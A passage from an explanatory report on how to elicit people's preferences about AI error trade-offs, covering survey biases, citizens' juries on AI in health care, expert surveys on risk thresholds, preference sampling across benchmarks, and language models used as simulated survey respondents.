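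People's stated priorities and written comments did little to help predict their individual choices. A model based on everyone's scores ranked 65.8% of pairs of answers correctly. Adding a person's stated priorities didn't detectably improve accuracy, and adding their written comments from other conversations raised it by 0.13 percentage points. One reason may be that the priority ratings were close to the maximum, averaging 89.6 out of 100 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factuality, which left little room to tell people apart. The scores are also revealed preferences only in a weak sense, because a participant who gave a false answer a high score didn't have to act on it.

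### Choosing an AI partner

In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played a computer game in which they and an AI partner chased moving targets to earn points for their team. Each participant played with two of five AI partners, rated both on statements such as "The bot was fun to play with", and picked a favourite. They did this once with few targets and once with many.

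Objective measures, such as the scores and how often the AI partner took a target the person was pursuing, predicted the favourite with 62% accuracy. The ratings predicted it with 84% accuracy when targets were scarce and 81% when they were plentiful. When targets were scarce, the highest-scoring teams had an AI partner that ignored what the person was trying to do, but participants picked that partner in only 20% of its comparisons. Participants tended to prefer partners whose scores were close to their own.

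The gap between 62% and 84% probably overstates how well the ratings predict choices. Participants rated their partners and picked a favourite in the same questionnaire, and someone who has just rated one partner as more fun will tend to pick it. Everyone also received $5 whatever the team scored, so participants lost no money by choosing a weaker but more considerate partner. The study is good evidence that performance figures alone don't predict which system people want to work with, but it doesn't show that a questionnaire completed before the game would have predicted their choices any better.

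### Why answers shift

Few people have any feel for the difference between a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 4,000. Otway and Cohen point out that people are poor intuitive statisticians and respond to risks as they perceive them. Harder choices also seem to be less predictable. In the lottery experiment, the AI model given all 13 earlier choices correctly predicted 99% of the easy new choices but only 69% of the hard ones.

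Framing affects people's choices even when the underlying trade-off stays the same. In one of Ellis and Huang's questions, people choose between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one. Another question divides both probabilities by four, giving a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger. People often take the certain prize in the first question but the larger, less likely prize in the second. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, dividing both probabilities by four should not change which option a person prefers.

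Three-quarters of participants reversed a preference, in either direction, at least once in four comparisons of this kind. Some of these reversals must be noise, since a person choosing at random would average two. But if people especially value certainty, a question about eliminating the clinic's last miss could produce a higher W than one about reducing misses from 6 to 5.

Respondents may also answer differently from how they would choose in practice because their answers have no consequences for them. A patient can ask for system A instead of B without opening any of the 114 extra false alarms. Economists call the gap between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) describes its role in choice experiments as undeniable, although individual studies disagree. The paper found that only 2.7%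 of publications on choice experiments had any link to hypothetical bias or to whether results hold outside the survey. Researchers often have no real choices to compare the answers with.

Chen and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often construct preferences as they answer, so some people may have no settled preference beforehand. This fits the bowel-screening study, in which the extra slides about false positives changed some people's answers. The second answer may be better informed, as it may be after a group discussion, so a change isn't necessarily a mistake.

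### Getting more dependable answers

The most direct remedy for hypothetical bias is to give the answers real consequences. Ellis and Huang did this with money, but they paid everybody, so their experiment can't show how much the payment improved the answers. Researchers can't make a missed cancer a real consequence of a survey answer, so they use substitutes. They can tell respondents that their answers will influence a decision, ask them to swear to answer honestly, or warn them that people often choose differently when a choice is hypothetical.

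Haghani and colleagues reviewed 56 articles that tested remedies like these and found them effective overall, with some variation. They recommend using at least one in every choice experiment. But some of the articles only compared one hypothetical survey with another. That comparison can show that an oath changed the answers, but not that it brought them closer to what people would really do. The clinic could tell its nurses that their answers will set the system's cut-off, if this is true.

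Repeating questions can reveal noise, as it did in the Australian breast-screening survey. Averaging can remove much of this noise from a group's results, but measuring one person's preferences takes far more data. Chen and colleagues used half of each person's conversations to estimate how much that person valued features such as length, then did the same with the other half. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations with the same amount of data produced similarly low correlations even when the simulated people had stable differences, so about six conversations were too few to measure one person's taste.

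The reasons participants gave for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between the two halves. But those reasons had little connection with the measured features of the answers. A person can give the same explanation every time even if it isn't what caused the choice, so consistency alone is weak evidence that what people say will predict their behaviour.

Letting people use a system before asking about it also seems sensible, though the evidence is thin. In the game, participants already knew the AI partners when they rated them, but Mayer and colleagues had no comparison group that rated them beforehand. In the PRISM data, people's requests about length predicted their later scores, so experience may help them notice what they want. But general familiarity with language models made no detectable difference to how well stated priorities matched scores.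 If experience helps, it may have to be experience with the particular system and its errors.

A short trial would give the clinic's nurses a skewed view of those errors. A nurse who handled 200 messages under system B would see about 15 false alarms and, more likely than not, no misses. The clinic would need someone to review the unflagged messages and show the nurses what the system had missed.

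### Why behaviour can mislead too

Like survey answers, behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people prefer. People can only choose from what is available. If a clinic has bought system B, the nurses' continued use of it doesn't show that they prefer it to A or C. Haghani and colleagues note that with data from real markets, researchers often can't tell which options people considered, and the options may vary too little to show how people would trade one feature for another. Researchers also have no behaviour to study for a system that nobody has used yet.

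A change in behavior can look like acceptance of risk when it has another cause. Starr observed that Americans drove more as driving became safer, and took this as a sign of the level of risk that society accepts. Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable income rose about fourfold after inflation while participation in car travel rose about sevenfold. More people may have driven because they could afford a car.

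Another difficulty is that users often cannot see an AI system's errors. Suppose a nurse has a W of 60, so she should choose system A, but she learns of only one miss in three. She will in effect weigh misses as though W were 20. The weighted error total is then 210 for A, 136 for B and 148.5 for C, so she picks B. Anyone who inferred her W from that choice would put it between 15.8 and 57, although she would have chosen A if she had known about every miss.

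The preference for long answers in PRISM may involve a similar problem. If people reward length because they take it as a sign that an answer is factual, a developer who trains a model on their scores could make it wordier without making it more accurate. A survey can at least show people both kinds of error in equal detail before they choose.

### Matching the measure to the decision

To predict whether nurses will keep using a system, the clinic should let them try it and watch what they do. Their ratings after the trial are also worth collecting, because a system can perform well and still be unpleasant to work with. To set a cut-off for one nurse, the clinic would probably learn more by giving her a few difficult comparisons than by asking her to describe her policy.

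Patients don't choose the message system and rarely find out what it missed, so the clinic can learn almost nothing from their behaviour about how many misses they would accept. It has to ask them, preferably by having them choose between options that state the number of each error, and by explaining honestly how it will use the answers. General importance ratings can help the clinic decide what to ask about but are a poor source of weights. If it cares about a specific property, such as the length of a system's summaries, it should ask about that property directly.

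When answers and behaviour disagree, the clinic should look for the reason before deciding which to use. For example, if the nurses' answers imply a W of 60 and their behaviour a W of 20, the clinic could show the nurses the messages the system missed and let them choose again. If they still choose B, the survey probably overstated how many false alarms they would put up with. If they switch to A, their original choice was based on what they had been able to see, which didn't include the missed messages.

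## Juries, assemblies and consultations

Nurses who are shown the messages that a system missed can answer again with better information. A deliberative process gives members of the public a similar opportunity. Organizers bring together a small group of people who roughly mirror the population, give them time to learn about a question and argue about it, and then ask for their conclusions and reasons. These processes include citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, which vary in size and length. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) mentions prominent examples on same-sex marriage and abortion in Ireland and on climate change in France.

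### How a jury works

Suppose the clinic wants a jury of patients to decide how many false alarms its nurses should accept to avoid one missed message. It would invite a random sample of its patients. Volunteers are rarely typical, so the clinic would then choose about 25 who together match its patients in age, sex, education and so on. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) describes a national Australian jury on AI in health care that recruited this way in 2023. Its organizers began with 6,000 randomly selected households and used an algorithm to pick a balanced group from the volunteers.

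The jurors would next hear evidence from both sides and question the witnesses. A nurse could explain what it's like to open 190 messages that could have waited, and a patient could describe having an urgent message overlooked. Jurors would then discuss the options in small groups, each with a facilitator who encourages quieter members to speak and doesn't share their own opinion. Finally, each juror would vote in private and write down their reasons. If the clinic also held a private vote before the evidence, it could see how many jurors had changed their minds.

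A survey can include background information too, but its designers have to guess what respondents need to know. A juror can ask whether the nurses read the unflagged messages by the end of the day, which greatly affects how harmful a miss is. Jurors can also attach conditions, such as accepting system B only if someone checks a sample of unflagged messages every week. The jurors' reasons help the clinic judge whether their answer still applies when something changes.

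Jurors answer a slightly different question from survey respondents. According to the RSA's *What is a citizens' jury?*, juries encourage people to seek a consensus or compromise in the interests of society instead of their own. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations* found that an online jury and an in-person jury both considered how their recommendations would affect the health service's funding and capacity. Participants in the bowel-screening study had no reason to think about the queue for colonoscopies, but a jury might well have done so. A jury's verdict is therefore more suitable than survey answers for a system that serves everyone, though it doesn't measure each juror's own tolerance.

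The main drawback is the time deliberation takes, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out. The 36 jurors on two English juries about AI each received £525, including expenses. That comes to £18,900 for 180 days of their time, not counting facilitators, witnesses and venues.

### The English juries on accuracy and explanation

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of two juries held in early 2019, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, with 18 members each. Over five days, they considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. A patient-safety research centre in Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sponsored the juries. The ICO was preparing guidance on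 explaining AI decisions.

On the first two days, one expert introduced the trade-off between accuracy and explanations, another covered the law, a third argued for accuracy and a fourth for explanations. The jurors then discussed four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use they chose among the same three hypothetical systems, whose accuracy levels appear in the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019). The table shows how many of the 36 jurors voted for each system.

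| | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought accurate decisions would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. They saw less use for an explanation, partly because stroke patients don't usually get one now. One group compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". A few jurors disagreed. They worried that doctors would rely too heavily on a system that couldn't explain its decisions, or asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake.

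Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment, because they doubted there was always one best person for a job. They also thought an explanation would help rejected applicants improve. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to understand what they needed to change, and people to be able to spot and challenge bias. No juror concluded that AI should explain its decisions in every context, and only one wanted explanations where a human wouldn't normally give one.

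The researchers held no vote on these cases before the deliberation, so the number of jurors who changed their minds is unknown. The only earlier figures come from a recruitment question about fully automating more decisions as systems become more accurate. Of the 36 people selected, 23 were "not very" or "not at all" comfortable with this idea. That number isn't directly comparable with the votes, because the question was about removing people from decisions in general and did not mention explanations. HeRC's project summary, *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, reports that jurors initially worried about unemployment, hacking and robots taking over, and later also recognized benefits such as avoiding human error.

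The votes put rough bounds on how much accuracy jurors would give up for an explanation. The 31 people who chose the most accurate system for strokes would not give up 10 percentage points for a partial explanation, or 20 points for a full one. The 15 who wanted a full explanation in criminal justice would give up 20 points. But if two systems' accuracy differed by 1 or 2 points, many of the 31 might prefer the one that provides an explanation. The votes can't provide a W, because accuracy combines both kinds of error.

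Asking people to give something up probably matters more here than the five days of discussion. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but the doctors did not have to accept lower accuracy in return. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which respondents had to trade accuracy against explainability on a slider, and they put accuracy first. The juries' distinctive contribution was the jurors' reasons for their choices. An organization introducing AI somewhere new can ask whether the people affected could use an explanation to improve their chances or challenge the decision.

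### Later deliberations on AI

More recent juries have tended to discuss the conditions for using AI instead of choosing between error rates. The Australian jury considered whether, and in what circumstances, the country's health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Twenty-eight people completed the process, which took 15 days online and three days in person in Sydney.

*Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, by Frost, Aquino and colleagues, describes separate Australian discussion groups that supported AI in health care if it was adequately controlled, solved an existing problem and gave patients better access to information about their health. The groups opposed systems that would reduce contact between patients and doctors or take decisions away from health professionals. A benchmark that measures only accuracy would not cover either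 objection.

*Community perspectives on health AI* (Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues, 2026) reports on five online deliberations held in 2024 with 159 people in Michigan. Participants received a booklet about two weeks in advance, then spent five and a half hours listening to presentations and talking in groups of six to eight. They hoped for faster and more accurate diagnoses, shorter waits and less paperwork. They also wanted to know when their care involved AI, how it reached decisions and who was responsible for it. At $200 per participant, a session of this length costs much less than a five-day jury, but it leaves less time to work through numerical trade-offs.

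Some local authorities have moved towards longer-lasting arrangements. *Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI continues to inspire and grow* (Kaleem, 2024) describes a panel whose members are trained in AI and have helped Manchester City Council consider its use in public services. Unlike a one-off jury, a standing panel can review a system again after the council has used it for a year. But trained members may gradually become less like the public they were chosen to represent. The nearby Liverpool City Region held a residents' assembly, whose final report is *The Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Rempel, Leeming and colleagues, 2025).

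AI developers can also sponsor deliberation. The RSA (2019), a British charity, set up a citizens' jury in partnership with the AI company DeepMind. Between 25 and 29 people met for three and a half days, with several months to reflect, and made recommendations about automated decision systems in public institutions. The organizers wanted to understand what stopped people from trusting these systems and whether juries could eventually help oversee them. The exercise can help decide who should supervise a system, but it doesn't give the developer a target error rate.

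### Does the organizer decide the answer?

Organizers choose the question, the options and the witnesses, and any of these can affect the verdict. In the English juries, the choice between accuracy and explanation was partly artificial. Some experts argue that developers can find ways to explain highly accurate systems. The ICO acknowledges that the design may have led jurors to put too much trust in accuracy. The questions also encouraged jurors to imagine being among the majority who receive a correct decision. Some industry representatives who later discussed the findings doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

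The choice of witnesses may also have affected the results. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. A kidney patient gives jurors a vivid reason to want the best possible match, and a rejected applicant might have strengthened the case for explanations. The contrast the juries showed between medicine and the other fields could therefore be too large or too small.

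To guard against bias, the English organizers had three people with no stake in the outcome review the scenarios, presentations and questionnaires, and the researchers who designed the juries did not analyse the jurors' comments. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research suggesting that elites cannot easily manipulate such groups through framing. That research is reassuring about political pressure, but jurors who may choose only among three systems still can't ask for a fourth. *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, a study of a jury on AI in energy infrastructure, examines how the method shaped what citizens could discuss and decide.

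The clinic could test the effect of framing directly by telling one jury that system C misses 6 urgent messages per 1,000 and another that it catches 88% of them. If the two juries reached very different verdicts, neither verdict would be a safe basis for a pass mark.

### Small groups and persuasive speakers

A sample of 36 people is too small to measure public opinion precisely. Even if they had been chosen at random and had voted independently, the 86% support for the most accurate stroke system would have a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 94%. For the 42% who wanted a full explanation in criminal justice, the interval would be about 27% to 58%. The stroke result still shows a clear majority, but the criminal justice result doesn't establish which system the public would prefer.

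The jurors were not a random sample either. The Jefferson Center, the US organization that helped to run the juries, lists the recruitment method as random selection, but 32 of the 36 jurors came through adverts on a job website. To compensate, the organizers chose people from 451 applicants to match the population of England, including its views on automation. The Michigan researchers recruited through community groups and reached many people whom surveys often miss, but 47% of their participants worked in health care. The Australian lottery came closer to a random sample, although people still had to volunteer for an 18-day process.

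Defenders of juries can reply that juries are meant to find out what people think after learning about an issue, which a large survey of people who haven't done so can't show. Organizers can also combine a jury's deliberation with input from many more people. *From Clicks to Consensus* describes a 2024 German assembly on disinformation whose members worked with contributions from thousands of people online. By comparison, CENTRIC's (2025) consultation on police use of AI drew on the views of more than 10,000 people across the UK. For the clinic, a jury could sensibly identify the relevant harms and conditions first, and a choice experiment could then estimate W among a larger number of patients.

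Discussion also lets one persuasive person influence a whole room. The Manchester and Coventry juries had the same programme and presentations, and they mostly voted alike. In the recruitment case, however, Manchester jurors gave each of the three systems six votes, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. If the groups had been alike and everyone had voted independently, a difference this large in votes for the middle system would occur about 2% of the time in a single case, and about 7% of the time in at least one of four cases. The difference may be due to chance, but it is also consistent with an argument having persuaded jurors in one room and not the other.

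Voting was anonymous in both juries, which protects people from pressure when they vote but not from earlier influence, which good facilitation helps to reduce. Frost and colleagues assessed the Australian jury using questionnaires, documents and transcripts, and found evidence that it met 67 of 77 quality criteria. It did not meet three, one did not apply, and the researchers had added the other six too late to ask the jurors about them. The transcripts showed facilitators encouraging people who weren't used to public speaking, though the assessors thought the facilitators could have done more. Three of the four assessors had helped to run the jury, so an outside team might have been stricter.

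Running several separate juries and comparing their results is probably the best protection against a dominant speaker. If a project can afford only one jury, votes before and after the discussion would at least show whether opinions had converged. Convergence alone wouldn't prove undue influence, because a good argument should sometimes lead people to agree.

### Whether sponsors act on the verdict

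A sponsor can hold a jury for publicity and then ignore it, but the findings of the English juries informed guidance by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance tells organizations to consider context when they explain decisions, which was the jurors' main conclusion. Jurors and policymakers also met at a workshop in May 2019. Another set of juries, described in NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens' Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic*, informed public awareness campaigns about a local system of shared care records, and an advisory board used the findings to recommend changes to how a national system communicates with the public.

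These examples show that public bodies sometimes use the results, but not how often. The organizations that reported them were involved in the juries, so they have a reason to publicize successes. A sponsor is easier to hold to account if it announces beforehand which decision the jury will inform and promises to explain publicly why it rejected any recommendation.

Sponsors can also reduce a verdict's influence without rejecting it. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) scores possible policies by combining lay people's ratings with experts' estimates of cost and a language model's estimates of how much harm each policy would prevent. Equal weights selected only a few popular, cheap policies, whereas putting more weight on preventing harm selected a large and varied set. If the clinic combines its jury's verdict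 with a cost estimate, it should publish the weights, because they can affect the result as much as the verdict does.

### Rare and severe harms

Deliberation may be most valuable for harms that are very unlikely but could affect millions of people, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. Survey respondents already struggle to tell small risks apart, and these risks are far smaller. People's behaviour is no better a guide, because nobody has knowingly chosen how much of this risk to accept.

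How the risk is expressed also makes a great difference. Suppose the limit for a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 per system per year. At that constant risk, one system has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe over 50 years. With 20 such systems, each creating a separate risk, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 in 100. A person could reasonably accept 1 in 100,000 and reject 1 in 100, even though the second figure follows from the first. A jury has time to work through these figures and to ask who would benefit from taking the risk. This would probably produce more consistent answers, but the juries described here did not test it.

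Even a well-considered limit would be hard to enforce. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 in a million cases, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure, and those trials would have to resemble real use. No such trials exist for an event that has never happened. It may therefore be more useful to ask jurors what evidence they would need before a release, which abilities a system should never have, and who should be able to stop it.

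### What experts agree on about thresholds

Experts have considered some of these questions for the most capable AI systems. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society to complete a survey in September and October 2024. The 166 who responded rated their agreement with up to 98 statements about thresholds, which are predefined points above which developers need additional safeguards. The scale ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

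The specialists agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how they are set (1.54). The second result helps to explain their views on who should be involved:

| | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| **Who should set thresholds** | |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
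| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| **Who should provide input** | |
| Universities and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organizations | 1.28 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| The people most affected | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The public came last, and some respondents warned that people without technical knowledge might have little to contribute. That concern is reasonable for a questionnaire sent to people with no preparation, but less convincing for juries, which are designed to give members the knowledge they lack. The English jurors had no special expertise, yet they gave specific reasons for treating a kidney match differently from a job application.

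The respondents supported separate limits for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). They also favoured one level above which a risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which it needs no further safeguards (0.91). Between these levels, they thought companies should reduce the risk unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). This leaves room for public judgement, because "grossly disproportionate" doesn't specify a ratio of cost to benefit.

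The specialists agreed less on where the numbers should come from. Expert opinion, limits in other industries and cost-benefit analysis all received weak support, at around 0.6. Using the risks that people accept in everyday life, as Chauncey Starr had proposed, scored −0.02. The specialists thought that estimates of risk should inform decisions about release (1.22), but they were neutral on banning every system that exceeded a limit (0.00), mainly because those estimates are unreliable.

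The survey asked what thresholds should look like, not what probability of disaster respondents would accept. It also did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, which Schuett and colleagues acknowledge may have made thresholds seem desirable. Only 116 people finished the questionnaire, and almost a third of participants lived in the United States.

A public consultation ran alongside the survey from July to October 2024 on the website of OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy initiative. It had six open questions and attracted 45 participants, three of whom had also taken part in the survey. In most of the comments on computing power, participants argued that governments shouldn't rely on it alone to identify dangerous systems, and 25 participants called it an imperfect indicator of risk. Eight said the public should be consulted when thresholds are set.

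Anyone could take part in the consultation, but that didn't make the participants typical of the public. The organizers publicized it through a blog post, email and LinkedIn, and the participants recommended 79 publications and other resources on the subject. The consultation is best treated as a second source of specialist opinion. Selecting participants by lottery would have reached people who had never heard of OECD.AI but would still be affected if something went badly wrong.

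### The limits that developers publish

After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

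All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Some commitments became weaker in later versions without a clear justification. Several companies judged risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry.

The scores measure published commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than it has committed to in its framework. The standard was demanding, and some of the assessors had helped to develop it. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so unrealistic expectations can't fully explain the low scores.

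These documents are gaining legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. But it is hard to show that a developer has broken a promise to avoid "severe" risks when nobody has defined "severe".

The same vagueness makes it hard to consult the public. Two jurors could endorse the same limit on "severe" harm while one was thinking of ten deaths and the other of a million. Before asking jurors whether its limit is acceptable, a developer would have to describe the harm, estimate how likely it is over a stated period, and explain how uncertain the estimate is.

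## Simulated preference profiles and how they compare with real answers

A jury takes days and a choice experiment usually needs hundreds of respondents, so some researchers instead use simulated profiles, made up of preferences that no real person has stated. They assume the weights, draw them at random, or have a language model answer as if it were a patient or a nurse. People call all three "synthetic", but assumed and random weights show what would follow if stakeholders had certain preferences. Researchers use language models to predict the preferences stakeholders really have, so they need to check the predictions against real answers.

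### Weights that a researcher assumes

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market for AI models with 51 groups of consumers. They set by hand how much each group valued six abilities, such as coding, safety and communication. They tested what happens when a benchmark's designers keep its questions and weights private. Keeping them private narrowed the gap between a model's score and consumers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Because the simulation calculates satisfaction from the assumed preferences, it can't measure how satisfied real users would be. Dave and colleagues present it as a way to generate hypotheses, which seems right.

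Assumed preferences are also useful for testing a measuring method. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for learning how people think humanitarian aid should be shared out. People's true priorities are unknown, so real answers can't be used to check whether such a model has recovered them. Nowak fixed the priorities of an imaginary population, generated 5.6 million survey sessions from them, and checked whether the model could recover those priorities. It passed all sixteen checks, although Nowak notes that two were weaker than their titles suggest. The model has not yet been trained on real answers.

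The clinic could run a small version of this test by generating answers from 300 imaginary nurses with a W of 60, adding some careless mistakes, and checking whether its planned analysis returned a figure near 60. If the analysis returned 20, the clinic could fix the design before taking up any real nurse's time. A successful test would not measure the real nurses' W.

### Weights drawn at random

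When nobody knows the right weights, a researcher can try a great many. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, calls this preference sampling:

1. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1, with one weight for each measure.
2. Multiply each model's scores by the weights and add up the results.
3. Record which model has the highest total, and repeat.

A model's final score is the percentage of draws it wins. The weights in each draw come from a Dirichlet distribution, which a researcher controls by giving each measure a number. If every number is 1, all combinations of weights are equally likely. Raising one number gives that measure more weight on average, and raising all of them together keeps the draws closer to the average.

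Steinle applied the method to published results from two sets of tests for language models. On TrustLLM, which covers 21 models and six characteristics, GPT-4 won 44.8% of draws when the number for each characteristic was 1. Steinle then doubled the number for privacy, which raised its average weight from 17% to 29%, and Llama-2 moved into first place. This would show a buyer about to choose GPT-4 that the choice depends on how much privacy matters.

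Counting only wins ignores reliable runners-up. The model ERNIE had the second-highest average score on TrustLLM but won none of the simulated draws, while Open-Assistant, which came 17th on average, won 9.8% of them. Steinle acknowledges this drawback and suggests further work on rewarding models that come close.

### Why some unbeaten models never win

A model is Pareto optimal if no other model beats it on every measure. Of the models tested, 11 of 21 in TrustLLM and 7 of 8 in DecodingTrust were Pareto optimal. After 100 million draws of simulated preferences, only 5 of those 11 and 4 of those 7 had ever won.

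The clinic's systems show how this can happen. Suppose a vendor offers a system E, with 2 misses and 150 false alarms per 1,000 messages. System A has fewer misses (1) but more false alarms (190), and system B has fewer false alarms (76) but more misses (3), so neither beats E on both. E's weighted error total is 2W + 150, which is lower than A's only if W is below 40 and lower than B's only if W is above 74. No value of W meets both conditions, so E never has the lowest total.

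On a graph of misses against false alarms, the straight line from A to B passes through 2 misses and 133 false alarms. E has 150 false alarms for the same number of misses, so it lies on the worse side of the line. A weighted sum can pick only systems on the outer edge that such lines form, called the convex hull. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, found the same problem when they compared eleven ways to run an emergency department. None was beaten on both waiting time and opening hours, but four could not rank first under any fixed weights.

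It also explains some of Steinle's results. In DecodingTrust, the average of GPT-3.5's and Llama-2's scores is higher than Vicuna's score on all eight measures, so at least one of those two models must outscore Vicuna overall, whatever the weights. Steinle writes that the set of winners approaches the full set of unbeaten models as the number of draws grows, but Vicuna is a counterexample because it is unbeaten and can never win. RedPajama could win in principle, but only with about 60% of the weight on fairness, 40% on resisting misleading examples and almost nothing on the other six measures. Random draws practically never produce that combination.

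Steinle goes too far in concluding that unbeaten models that never win shouldn't count as trustworthy, because this assumes that people care only about rates of exchange. For example, a doctor who will accept at most 2 misses, and otherwise wants as few false alarms as possible, should choose E over A and B.

### What a winning percentage means

The percentages also depend on how the scores are expressed. Suppose the clinic gives misses and false alarms random weights that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely:

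| Share of draws won | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors as percentages of urgent and ordinary messages | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Errors as counts per 1,000 messages | 2% | 4% | 94% |

The systems are the same in both rows, but equal weights on the two percentages imply a W of 19, as in balanced accuracy, while equal weights on the counts imply a W of 1, as in accuracy. The clinic can't learn from either row what share of nurses would choose C, because no nurse supplied a weight.

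Preference sampling is most helpful when one system wins under nearly all reasonable weights. The clinic then doesn't need to know the exact value of W. If the winner changes with the weights, as it does here, the clinic has to find out what its nurses and patients think.

### Turning a language model into a respondent

The simplest way to simulate a respondent is to describe a person in a prompt and ask the model to answer as that person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the current interest in this method to Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 reproduced overall patterns in US political surveys by giving a model real participants' demographic details. A researcher can also ask the model what percentage of a population would choose each answer, without simulating individuals.

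*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes two variants that improve accuracy but require data from real respondents, which the clinic may not have. The first, often called a digital twin, gives the model an interview with a real person so that it can answer new questions on that person's behalf. The second, fine-tuning, trains the model further on past survey answers.

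### How close the averages are

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measure a model's accuracy in a unit that survey organizers can use. A model is worth r respondents if its estimates are, on average, as accurate as a survey of r randomly chosen people:

r = V / G

Here G is the model's average squared error and V is the average variance of one person's answer. That variance is 0.48 for a question that splits people 60 to 40.

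Sixteen models were tested on 961 questions from seven survey programmes. Each model was about as accurate as a survey of between 6 and 23 people, and the best was Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available. On 250 questions from polls held in October and November 2026, after the models had been trained, the range was 7 to 49 people. If a question splits people 60 to 40, a survey of 23 people is typically wrong by about 10 percentage points, and a survey of 49 by about 7.

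That is impressive for an estimate that involves no interviews, but it is only about as accurate as a very small poll. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, so a good average doesn't mean that the estimate for a particular question is reliable. The models may also have seen some of the answers to the older surveys during training. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 345 respondents on the General Social Survey, a widely cited US survey, but only as accurate as 13 to 79 respondents on the other six survey programmes.

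Matching published totals also doesn't show that a model has simulated individual respondents. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites the argument that a model could get the totals right by estimating them directly, without reproducing how groups differ. Bang and colleagues found that simulating a panel of sixteen people was not consistently better than asking the model for the percentages directly.

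### Too little variety, and the wrong differences

Simulated people tend to resemble one another more than real people do. For *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), researchers built 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on the details of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The real answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the simulated ones along about five. The models seemed to rely on a few cues about each person. At the clinic, a simulation like this might make every older patient anxious about both missed messages and privacy, when many real patients worry about only one.

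*Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites evidence that neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey. These correlations matter for trade-offs, which depend on how a person's views relate to each other. The paper also cites research in which a conventional statistical model did as well as the best language-model respondents.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers registered their predictions before the human survey. The simulated respondents ranked 22 questions by average answer in an order that matched the human ranking fairly well (correlation 0.71), but they agreed with each other more than people did. They correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups for three of the four types of group tested, though some individual errors were large. They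 predicted that city and county residents would keep their windows open for almost the same length of time, but city residents kept them open noticeably longer. They also predicted that Black respondents would keep windows open for less time than White respondents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

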